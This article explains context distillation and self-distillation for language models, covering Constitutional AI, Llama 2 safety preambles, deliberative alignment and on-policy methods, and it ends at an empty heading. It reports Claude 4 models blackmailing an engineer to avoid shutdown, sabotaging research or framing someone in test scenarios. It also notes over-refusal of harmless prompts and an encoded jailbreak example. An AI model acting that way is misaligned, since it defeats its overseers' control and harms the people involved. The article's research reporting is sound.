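# Training language models on their own behavior under a changed prompt

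## What it means to train a model on its own answers to a different prompt

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers can change its behavior by changing the prompt, which is the text it receives, or by training it, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any prompt. One family of training methods combines the two. The developer gives the model a request under a prompt that brings out good behavior, keeps the answer, and trains the same model to produce that answer under a different prompt, usually one of the kind it will receive in use. The answers come from the model itself, not from a person or another model. Researchers have used this method to make models follow instructions that are no longer in the prompt, reduce sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated view even when it is wrong), make models more resistant to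 jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model complies), and improve mathematical reasoning.

### One set of weights, many behaviors

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so for each prompt x the model defines a distribution p(y | x) over responses y. A different prompt gives a different distribution, even though the model's weights stay the same.

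Developers used prompts to build assistants before they had better methods. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before each user's message. A network trained only to predict text then continued roughly as a polite, helpful assistant would. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this as conditioning in the probabilistic sense, meaning that the prompt makes helpful replies the most likely continuation. With other prompts, the same network can continue a speech by Barack Obama or an argument on a web forum.

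Models are just as sensitive to prompt changes that should not matter. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews measurements in which changes to separators, capitalization and spacing alone moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. For Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model, the best and worst prompts differed by 45 points. In Sadrieh's own experiments on four models, one wording was rarely best or worst across all examples, and on average 54% of the variability per example came from how a particular phrasing interacted with a particular question. Searching for a single good prompt therefore does little to solve the problem. But the variation also means that a model that gets a question wrong under one prompt may get it right under another without any new knowledge, and the training uses this gap.

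### The general form

Let x be a request, p₀ the model before training, and pθ the model during training, whose adjustable weights θ start out identical to those of p₀. The developer chooses two ways of turning x into a full prompt. The teacher prompt T(x) is the prompt on which the model produces the target. The student prompt S(x) is the prompt on which training teaches it to reproduce that target. Training then searches for weights that make

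D( p₀(y | T(x)), pθ(y | S(x)) )

small on average over many requests, where D is some measure of the distance between two distributions. A self-target is a training target that the model in training produced itself, usually on a different prompt. It can be a complete written response or a set of probabilities for each token.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) describes a version of this formula and contrasts it with classical distillation, in which a student model imitates a teacher with different weights and the difference in weights drives the learning. Here the teacher and student start with the same weights, so the difference has to come from the input each receives and what each predicts. In this version, the developer can also prompt the teacher to write out its reasoning, then remove that reasoning from the training target so that the student learns to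 give the final answer directly.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to do this. Fine-tuning means further training a model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a fixed response, and training raises the probability of each token in that response given the prompt and the tokens before it. To use self-targets, the developer samples the model's response to T(x), pairs it with S(x) and fine-tunes the model on the pair.

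The original context distillation loss, from Askell and colleagues, trains a model to match, without the prompt, the distribution it had with the prompt. Fine-tuning on the text of the teacher prompt has a different effect, which they illustrate with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt gives very high probability to 64 as the next item. A model only fine-tuned on the list does not give 64 a high probability straight away, although it will continue counting once a sequence is under way.

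### A worked example with two answers

The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same responses,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) ).

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero when the distributions P and Q are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. P is the teacher's distribution in forward KL and the student's in reverse KL.

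Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. On the teacher prompt the model gives A with probability 80% and B with 20%. On the student prompt it gives each 50%. Then:

- Forward KL = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193
- Reverse KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223

Training on either quantity raises the probability of A on the student prompt. If training can adjust only the log-odds of A, one gradient step of size 1 takes the student from 50% to about 57% under forward KL and to about 59% under reverse KL. In both cases, further steps bring the student to 80/20, where both divergences are zero and learning stops.

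The student ends up with the teacher's probabilities, 80% for A and 20% for B, rather than going on to 100% for A. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct, so if A is wrong, the same steps take the student from being wrong half the time to being wrong 80% of the time. This is where the worry about inherited errors comes from.

Supervised fine-tuning on sampled answers minimizes the forward KL divergence. A hundred samples from the teacher prompt would contain about eighty As and twenty Bs. The average loss on them, the cross-entropy, starts at 0.693 for the 50/50 student and falls to a minimum of 0.500 when the student reaches 80/20. The difference is the 0.193 computed above. A developer who kept only the most likely answer to each question, rather than sampling, would instead train the student toward 100/0, making it more confident than the teacher.

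With two answers and an adjustable student, the direction of the KL matters little unless the student starts far from the teacher. If the teacher still gives A 80% and the student gives it only 0.1%, forward KL is about 5.0, while reverse KL is about 1.6 and cannot exceed 1.61 however small the student's probability for A becomes. If training estimates reverse KL from the student's own responses, A also appears in only about one in a thousand of them. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe the same weakness, noting that when feedback covers only the tokens the student sampled, an alternative that the teacher prefers and the student almost never produces gets little direct correction. The direction also matters when the student cannot match the teacher. If the teacher's distribution has two peaks and the student can form only one,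 the student will spread across both under forward KL and tend to settle on one of them under reverse KL.

### Whose text the training uses

Researchers call a model's distribution over responses its policy. Data are on-policy when the current student wrote them, and off-policy when they came from another source, such as a person, another model or an earlier version of the student. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster. The moves are excellent, but they occur in positions a beginner will rarely reach. On-policy training with a teacher is closer to playing games while a coach grades every move.

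This distinction is easy to get wrong with self-targets. A response that p₀ generated from the teacher prompt came from the same weights that training is about to change, but it is off-policy for the student because the model might never have generated it from the student prompt. If the student makes an early mistake when generating its own response, the stored response doesn't show how to continue from there.

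In the on-policy version, the student writes the responses and the teacher only scores them. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. The current student responds to the student prompt, and the teacher then assigns a probability to each token of that response, given the teacher prompt. Training lowers a token's probability if the teacher's probability is lower than the student's, and raises it if the teacher's is higher. The student writes new responses at every step, so the training data reflect its current behavior. Other versions, which Song and Zheng catalogue, also update the teacher's weights, through periodic copies or a moving average of the student, so the p₀ in the formula changes slowly during training.

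### What the teacher prompt changes

The formula leaves T and S open, and the main methods differ chiefly in what they put there.

| The teacher prompt… | Example of a teacher prompt | Matching student prompt | Intended result | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adds instructions | A harmful request, with a hint that it is harmful and that the model must refuse | The request alone | The model acts on the instructions without seeing them | Context distillation |
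| removes a misleading cue | An exam question about inflation and savings | The same question with "THE ANSWER IS C", where C is wrong | The model ignores the cue | Consistency training |
| reveals an answer | A mathematics problem with its worked solution | The problem alone | The model solves more problems unaided | On-policy self-distillation |
| discourages a fault that the student prompt permits | A request for feedback, with an instruction not to flatter | The same request, with an instruction to flatter | The fault stays rare even where the prompt invites it | Recontextualization |

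The harmful request is based on the prompts in *EOPSA* (2026), a method for safety training. Its teacher prompt also tells the model not to mention the hints, because the student never sees them and an answer that referred to them would make no sense. A companion prompt for harmless requests tells the model not to refuse or add disclaimers. The inflation question comes from Han and colleagues, who use the same procedure to remove cues and to add information. They remove a cue by giving the teacher only part of the student prompt, and they add a safety fact by giving the teacher the whole student prompt plus that fact.

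*Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives a compact notation for training with a hint that reveals the answer. The teacher and student both predict the next token of the same partial solution, which the student wrote, but only the teacher's prompt contains the hint. The hint is privileged information, meaning information the model won't have when it is used.

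The names in the last column overlap because some describe the prompts and others describe the source of the text. Han and colleagues' method, for example, is both consistency training and on-policy. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats one form of cue removal as a kind of recontextualization, since a prompt with a sycophantic cue already invites the fault.

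### Neighboring methods

Distillation from a larger model uses the same loss functions, but the student can gain abilities from the larger model. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 8 billion weights, on the 32-billion-weight QwQ-32B's responses to 400,000 prompts, and the student learned to solve competition problems. A model trained on self-targets has no stronger model to learn from. Snell and colleagues treat performance on the teacher prompt as the general upper bound for the student, except when training combines several teacher prompts.

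When a model learns from human ratings, people compare responses and training favors the ones they prefer. With self-targets, nobody has to judge individual responses. Human judgment enters earlier, when someone chooses the prompt whose answers the model will be trained on. That can be an advantage where raters are easy to fool. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, note that a model nudged toward a wrong answer can produce a coherent argument for it, which human feedback might not catch. Their method doesn't require anyone to check whether the argument is valid, because it trains the model to reason as it would have without the nudge.

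The most closely related method is self-training with no change of prompt. T(x) and S(x) are then the same, so the distance is zero before the first step, and so is the expected update. But when Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own responses, its instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. They suggest that each finite batch differs a little from the model's true distribution, so each update moves the model slightly, and the stored samples then no longer match what it would produce. By contrast, *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-30B-Instruct on its own unchecked solutions raised its score on a set of programming problems from 42.4% to 55.3%. However, the sampling used a different temperature (which controls how often unlikely tokens appear) and cut off the least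 likely tokens. Like a changed prompt, this made the target differ from what the model would ordinarily produce.

Chua and colleagues isolated the effect of changing the prompt. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 chose a particular wrong answer 23 percentage points more often when the user suggested it. Fine-tuning on the model's ordinary answers to ordinary prompts reduced this gap to 16 points. Fine-tuning on the same number of tokens, but with the ordinary answers paired with prompts that contained a suggestion, reduced it to 3. So about a third of the improvement came from further fine-tuning of any kind, and without the control it would have looked like an effect of the changed prompt.

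### Why developers want it

These methods are attractive mostly for practical reasons. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, call them scalable and largely label-free, though they warn that agreement is not the same as correctness. A developer needs requests and two prompt templates, but not a stronger model to imitate, which may be expensive or may not exist. The developer can also generate fresh targets from the current model. Irpan and colleagues identify two problems with stored answers, which may reflect outdated guidelines or come from a weaker model and make the new one worse. In their experiments training newer models against sycophancy, old answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo gave worse results than fresh self-generated targets on every model they tried, apart from a tie on one measure for the smallest. Cue removal needs no labels, since the developer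 adds the cue and so knows how to leave it out. But the teacher prompts in *EOPSA* already state whether a request is harmful, and a prompt that reveals a worked solution requires somebody to have one, so in those cases the label has moved from the target into the teacher prompt. All the variants also need a teacher prompt on which the model already does better than on the student prompt, because, as Irpan and colleagues say of consistency training, the method strengthens existing good behavior and does not teach new kinds.

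## Context distillation: moving the effect of a prompt into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt the way it behaves with that prompt. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the technique in 2021 to save space and computation. They had used a prompt of fourteen conversations to make a text predictor act as an assistant, and the prompt filled most of the model's context window, which is the most text it can take in at once.

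The researchers wanted a model that responds as if those conversations had just taken place. Fine-tuning on the conversations would only have trained it to predict similar text, as in the counting example.

### The original loss and its data

Their loss is

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ pθ(X) )

where C is the fixed prompt and X is a passage of text. The passages come from a large corpus, so other people wrote the text and the model supplies only the probabilities of each next token. Those probabilities are self-targets, even though the text is off-policy.

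To build the data, the researchers put the prompt in front of each passage, followed by the label that opens a new user's turn. Half of the passages were ordinary pretraining text. The other half came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with a label that marked the answers as the assistant's. The prompt left room for about 1,500 tokens of passage. A model with 52 billion weights then processed each sequence once, and the researchers stored its 50 most probable next tokens at every position. Finally they fine-tuned on the passages without the prompt. At each position the loss was

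Σᵢ Pᵢ ln( Pᵢ / Qᵢ ) + R ln( R / S )

where i runs over the 50 stored tokens, P and Q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and R and S are what each has left over for all other tokens. If the 50 tokens hold 98% of the teacher's probability, the student learns to leave 2% for the other 65,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary, but not how to divide it among them.

The 52-billion-weight model supplied the probabilities for students of every size, down to 13 million weights, so only the largest student was trained on its own probabilities. For the smaller ones, the experiment mixed context distillation with ordinary distillation from a stronger model.

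On many of the tests, the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones. To measure toxicity, the researchers gave each model 1,000 sentence openings, sampled 25 continuations of each and scored them with an automatic detector. Without any intervention, larger models produced more toxic text. Prompting and distillation both reduced toxicity, by similar amounts in the larger models. However, the researchers asked the prompted and distilled models, but not the plain model, for a non-toxic ending to each opening. This makes the size of the reduction harder to interpret, though the comparison between prompting and distillation is fairer.

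At all model sizes, the prompt and the distillation each slightly lowered accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but the formatting of the passages had a much larger effect. Human raters who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence that distillation loses something. Distillation's advantage over fine-tuning on the prompt shrank considerably when they put two sample conversations back into the fine-tuned model's context.

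Nobody screened the targets in this experiment. Human judgment shaped them through the prompt, which two of the researchers had written ad hoc. The prompt contained no example of an assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the prompted models often avoided harmful behavior, apparently because that fit the character the conversations implied. Distillation copies everything the prompt brings out into the weights, including side effects like this one, whether or not they are welcome.

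### Templates, worked steps and examples

Snell and colleagues turned the technique into a general way of teaching tasks. Their developer supplies a source of task inputs, two templates that turn each input into a teacher prompt and a student prompt, and an answer extractor. The extractor, f, cuts the final answer out of the teacher's response y, and training maximizes the average of

log pθ( f(y) | S(x) )

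over inputs x and sampled responses y. In practice they matched probabilities token by token, estimating the teacher's distribution from 100 sampled tokens at each position to save memory.

An experiment on addition shows what the extractor is for. The researchers first fine-tuned the model T5-small on 500 sums with the digit-by-digit steps, called a scratchpad, written out before the answer. This model then solved many new sums, the extractor deleted the steps, and the student learned to give the total directly. Its accuracy on eight-digit sums without a scratchpad rose from 0% to 94.7%. In another experiment, the teacher prompt contained examples of English questions paired with SQL database queries, and the student prompt contained only the new question and the layout of the database.

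| Context removed from the student prompt | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Direct training on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions, ten language tasks (text-overlap score) | 9.0 | 34.7 | 43.4 | – |
| Four SQL examples (% exact matches) | 0.3 | 22.1 | 27.7 | 13.4 |
| Eight SQL examples (% exact matches) | 0.3 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 18.9 |
| Scratchpad for eight-digit addition (% correct) | 0 | 95 | 93 | 72 |

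In the SQL rows, direct training means fine-tuning on the four or eight examples. Distillation does better because the teacher can apply those few examples to many new questions, so the student gets far more training data. For addition, the baseline is a model fine-tuned first on the scratchpads and then on the answers alone.

Snell and colleagues don't describe a step for removing wrong answers, and the extractor would pass wrong totals as well as right ones. The addition teacher got about 7% of eight-digit sums wrong, but its student did slightly better, perhaps because the teacher's errors were scattered and had no pattern to learn. A student would learn a consistent error more easily. The evidence from language tasks is consistent with this. When the researchers distilled explanations of why certain answers were right or wrong, the students improved mostly on the tasks where the explanations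 had already helped the teacher (the correlation was 0.75).

A student can also attach the right behavior to the wrong signal. In one experiment, an index number in the student prompt stood for a task, and the researchers then reshuffled the numbers and trained again. When each number always came with the same kind of text, the student scored 68% with the correct number and 61% with the wrong one, so it was mostly recognizing the text and ignoring the number. When every number came with all kinds of text, the student scored 70% with the correct number and 16% with the wrong one. The choice of training inputs therefore determines which feature of the student prompt later triggers the distilled behavior.

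Researchers also use the same loss to load long documents into a model. *Cartridges* (2025) trains a small cache attached to the model to reproduce the model's predictions when a document is in its context. With the same amount of synthetic data, this objective added 3.7 percentage points of accuracy on LongHealth, a set of questions about long patient records. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) warns that distilling from a single question about a document risks overfitting, so the objective has to average over many questions. It also names safety and alignment prompts as prime candidates for distillation, since developers want those instructions to always apply.

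### Written rules as the context

By the end of 2022, Anthropic had stopped distilling the fourteen sample conversations into its assistants, because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its responses, improved the assistants much more. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) brought the idea back with written principles in place of sample conversations. They started with an assistant trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and had it correct itself.

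In their example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then add an instruction to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in that reply, and the model writes in its critique that the intrusion violates the neighbor's privacy. They next instruct the model to rewrite the reply, and it advises against the plan. The training example pairs the original request with the rewritten reply and omits the first reply, the critique and both instructions. The teacher prompt is therefore the whole exchange, while the student prompt is only the request.

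The researchers wrote 16 such pairs of instructions, which they called principles, and drew one at random for each round. They ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts, most machine-written and the rest from people trying to bait a model into producing harmful content. To preserve helpfulness, they also included the assistant's ordinary answers to 135,296 harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model, rather than the assistant that had written the answers, on the combined data, so the answers are self-targets only in a loose sense.

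The researchers used no outside check to screen individual revisions. They scored them with a preference model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which response people would prefer, but only to measure progress. By that measure, each round made the replies more harmless and less helpful. The revisions were usually better than the originals, even though the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. With large models, skipping the critique made almost no difference. A plausible-looking critique is therefore poor evidence that the revision is sound. In crowdworkers' comparisons, the resulting model was less harmful than the helpful-only assistant but more harmful than a model trained on human judgments of harm. It was less helpful than both. This stage served mainly as a starting point for reinforcement learning.

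*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta put a short safety preamble, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant," in front of adversarial prompts, then fine-tuned the model on the resulting answers without the preamble. Meta also added a check on each of these answers. Annotators had sorted the prompts by type of risk, so the preambles could be more specific. For a request to write a guide claiming that the moon landing was fake, the preamble named the category, disinformation, and told the model to refute the claim, give evidence and point to other sources. Answers produced with these specific preambles scored higher for safety than those produced with the generic one.

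The preamble also made the model's answers to harmless prompts worse and led it to refuse more legitimate requests, so the developers used the method only on adversarial prompts. Even on those prompts, it could worsen an already good answer, because the model overemphasized the preamble and raised vague, generic concerns. The developers therefore scored the original and new answers with a safety reward model, trained on human annotators' choices of the safest of several responses. They added the new answer to the training data only if it scored higher.

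This check draws on judgments from outside the model, and it limited the damage to good answers. But the reward model learned which answer is safest, so it doesn't directly test whether an answer is true or useful. *Llama 2* also reports false refusals from the safety training as a whole, and more safety data in the reinforcement learning stage produced more of them. The rate stayed at about 0.05% on ordinary helpfulness prompts but was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a kind of candy.

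*Aya Model* (2024) extended safety distillation to many languages by translating harmful prompts and collecting refusals from a separate teacher model. The refusals therefore reflected the teacher's habits rather than the student's.

*Deliberative alignment* (OpenAI, December 2024) applied context distillation to models that reason in writing before they answer. The method starts with a reasoning model trained for helpfulness, without any safety data. For each safety-related conversation, the developers put the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety specification into the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The model writes out its reasoning, referring to the specification, and then answers. The developers then delete the specification and fine-tune the model on the conversation, the reasoning and the answer.

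OpenAI's student learns to recall the rules and apply them in written reasoning, whereas Snell and colleagues trained theirs to do addition without writing out the steps. In a published example, a user encodes a request for untraceable payment methods so that it looks like gibberish. The model decodes it, recalls that the policy forbids helping people evade the police, and refuses. Constitutional AI trains only on the final replies, so its student never sees the principles and has to infer them.

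Deliberative alignment uses a reward model, given the safety specification, to filter examples before fine-tuning and to supply rewards during reinforcement learning. The reward model can check whether an answer follows the specification, but not whether the specification is right. If it consistently misapplies a rule, both stages will train the error into the model. OpenAI reports that the resulting model, o1, refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o. But o1 also differed from GPT-4o in being trained as a reasoning model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from distilling the specification.

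A later paper, *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), describes this fine-tuning stage as a form of context distillation and lists several later projects that collected similar reasoning data for open models. Many such projects use a teacher stronger than the student. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), for example, the students learn from larger reasoning models, and larger teachers give safer answers.

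### Distilling principles into Claude

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent account from a laboratory. It describes work to correct a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios where Claude acted as an autonomous agent, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competitor's research or framed somebody for a crime. Such scenarios are called honeypots because they offer the model a tempting but unethical way to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three of them.

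The researchers generated new honeypots resembling the test and sampled Claude's responses. Another language model discarded every transcript in which Claude misbehaved. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts lowered the misalignment rate only to 15%. They then sampled responses with added instructions in the system prompt, filtered them the same way, and removed the instructions before training. The most effective instructions were to be open about uncertainty, leave final decisions to humans and be "deeply opposed to deception." Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

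The judge had removed the misbehavior from both sets of data, so the gap between 15% and 3% came from how the assistant declined. It wrote more about its ethical reasons when it had the instructions, and often just carried on with the task when it didn't. The benefit also held in a smaller set of comparisons in which every version had exactly 8,000 transcripts. This is strong evidence that changing the prompt had a benefit that filtering could not provide.

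The researchers got worse results when they selected transcripts with the preference model they normally used in reinforcement learning than when they used the judge. They suspect that the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how to behave in these scenarios. If so, it may have let through transcripts with the same faults as its own judgment.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate on honeypots |
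|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered by the judge, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, sampled with added instructions | about 3% |
| The same method, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the prompts | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the responses | 19% |

In the first rows of the table, the training scenarios closely resemble the test, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from the training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

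The advice data avoid this problem because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Claude first answered with a relevant section of Anthropic's principles in its system prompt. A new instance of Claude then read the conversation and the same section, and rewrote the answer to fit the section more closely. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, so adding instructions at the sampling stage achieved little on its own, although it had worked well for the honeypots. As in the revision rounds of Constitutional AI, Claude interpreted the principles, applied them and corrected the result, with no outside judge of individual answers. The independent evidence comes from testing the trained model in situations unlike the advice data, including a broader assessment of misaligned behavior on which it also did better than the honeypot-trained models.

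Answers can still contain traces of the instructions after the instructions are deleted. In a published sample from the honeypot data, the model's reasoning includes a statement that it is explicitly opposed to deception, which nearly repeats the deleted system prompt. That may be desirable here, since the developers want the model to adopt the principle as its own, but in other applications it is a defect. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) distills an expert's comments into a model that grades responses, and its pipeline discards every grading explanation that mentions the hidden comments. The trained grader closed about 80% of the performance gap, whether the prompt had contained the expert's full evaluation or only the written feedback. Discarding those explanations keeps the training targets usable without the comments, but it does not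 check whether the grades are correct.

The principles come from a document that Anthropic calls a constitution. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), this document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior, though Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, describes how a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite much of an earlier version that was not in its system prompt. The published constitution is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of Opus 4.5's published system prompt.

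Learning to recite a document is different from learning to act on it. Kutasov and colleagues also fine-tuned models directly on synthetic articles and stories about the constitution, which is closer to training on the list of numbers than to context distillation. This taught the facts of the constitution better than question-and-answer data did, and a large version cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Yet the models, including Opus 4.5, still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Anthropic combines the two kinds of training, and the researchers report that the improvements add up.

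### Descriptions of character

A teacher prompt can also describe what sort of agent the model is. *Open Character Training* (2025) does this for 11 personas and three small open models. The method turns a constitution written for each persona into pairs of better and worse responses, trains the model to favor the better ones, and then fine-tunes it on texts in which the character reflects on itself.

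Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used context distillation more directly, and with a trait that they could measure. They wanted agents that avoid large gambles with money and other resources, on the theory that developers could pay such an agent to cooperate even if its goals were bad. Their constitutions give it the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

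for x dollars. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the average of e^(−0.01x) is 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 = 0.684. The sure amount of equal value is −100 ln 0.684, or about $38. The agent should therefore accept a certain $40 in place of the gamble, but turn down a certain $5.

In this on-policy version of context distillation, the student wrote responses without the constitution, and a frozen copy of the same model scored them with the constitution in its system prompt. The experiment covered twelve constitutions and four models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. The training prompts described open-ended decisions, while the main test offered a menu of gambles with exact probabilities. With the constitution in the prompt, all four models complied to a similar degree. After distillation, the Gemma students nearly matched their prompted teachers on the main test,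 but the Qwen students improved much less. So even when a prompt works well, its effect may not transfer to the weights.

On all four models, statements of identity such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than procedures for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. The largest Gemma student also learned a cruder trait than the constitution described. It answered without calculating when gambles were close to the point of indifference, and was too cautious every time.

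The prompted copy was the only standard in this training, so the targets were not checked against human labels or by an outside judge. Afterwards, the researchers ran separate tests for side effects. General knowledge scores barely changed. The training had aimed only at the models' attitude to risk, but all four also became more inclined to prefer an immediate reward to a larger one later.

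## On-policy self-distillation and information the student lacks

The risk-averse agents learned through on-policy self-distillation, in which a model, acting as the teacher, scores its own responses with extra context in its prompt. Robert and Qader (2026) count more than two hundred works on the method in their critical review, *One Symptom, Three Levers*. In many of them, the teacher's prompt includes information beyond instructions, such as a worked solution to the problem or a program's error message. This information can make the teacher much better than the student, but the student won't have it when it is used and cannot learn some of what the teacher does with it.

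### One training step

Let r be the privileged information. One training step then runs as follows.

1. The student receives the problem alone and samples a response, token by token.
2. The teacher, which is the same model with r added to its prompt, assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position of that response.
3. The software computes the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities at each position and averages it over the response.
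4. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce that average. It treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed numbers, so this update does not change the teacher.

In Robert and Qader's illustration, the teacher prompt contains the question "What is 3 × 4?", the answer 12, and a request to read the solution and then reason through the problem. A model computes a raw score for every token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Under forward KL, the gradient for each raw score is the student's probability for that token minus the teacher's. If the student gives a token 30% and the teacher gives it 50%, the training step raises the token's score in proportion to 0.2. This calculation is repeated for all of the roughly 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary, at every position. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers provides much less feedback, typically a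 single reward for the whole response.

### Results with prompts, solutions and error messages

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applied these steps to system prompts that other researchers had optimized for particular tasks. With the medical prompt, the model answers multiple-choice questions and explains its choice. With the safety prompt, it decides whether statements drawn from collections of tweets and hate speech break safety standards. The safety scores therefore measure how well the model recognizes harmful text, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Training used reverse KL and a frozen teacher the same size as the student. The baseline was off-policy context distillation, which used forward KL and trained the student on responses written by the teacher.

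| Task and model (% correct) | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

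The on-policy student did better than the off-policy one in five of the six comparisons. Both students did better than the original model with the prompt, which Snell and colleagues had treated as the general upper bound. To explain a similar result in mathematics, Ye and colleagues suggest that the student benefits from practicing on training problems that the original model never had. The loss doesn't use correct answers, so it is unclear what the student learns from this practice. It may learn to apply the prompt more consistently.

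They also tested whether distilling the safety prompt damaged other abilities. The on-policy student kept its original accuracy on the medical questions and scored about 4 points higher than the off-policy student. However, in this test a 7-billion-parameter model taught a 3-billion-parameter one, so the result may not hold when a model teaches itself.

In another experiment, the model wrote its own context. Qwen3-8B solved mathematics problems without an answer key and drew general lessons from its attempts. With these lessons in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 75.0% to 77.6%, and distilling them into the weights raised it to 79.7%. Using labeled problems to choose the best set of lessons gave 80.9%, so most of the gain needed no labels. The lessons can still be wrong. One published lesson from Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, describes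 the holes as walls. The advice to avoid them is still sound, but the label-free procedure has no step that would correct the mistake.

Three other projects introduced closely related methods at about the same time. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a worked solution. According to Robert and Qader, this method matched or exceeded GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem and rewards those that do better than the group's average. GRPO used eight responses of up to 16,000 tokens per problem, while self-distillation used one response of at most 1,024. With forward KL, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 36.7% to 43.9% at the best checkpoint and ended training at 41.1%. AIME has only thirty questions, so the gain at the best checkpoint is about two questions. Each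 self-distillation step took nearly twice as long as a GRPO step on an 8-billion-weight model (20.6 seconds against 11.2), so the method can save time only by needing fewer steps.

Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, gave the teacher feedback from the environment instead of a written solution. The student writes a program, the computer runs it, and the teacher scores the same program with the resulting error message in its prompt. Robert and Qader report efficiency gains of the same order on code and on tasks for autonomous agents.

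*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) gave the teacher a demonstration of the task, to teach the student new skills without erasing old ones. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on two of the same tasks and three new ones. At the same accuracy on the new task, most versions of self-distillation preserved general abilities better than supervised fine-tuning did. But supervised fine-tuning reached the highest accuracy on most tasks.

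### Forward or reverse KL, and a frozen or moving teacher

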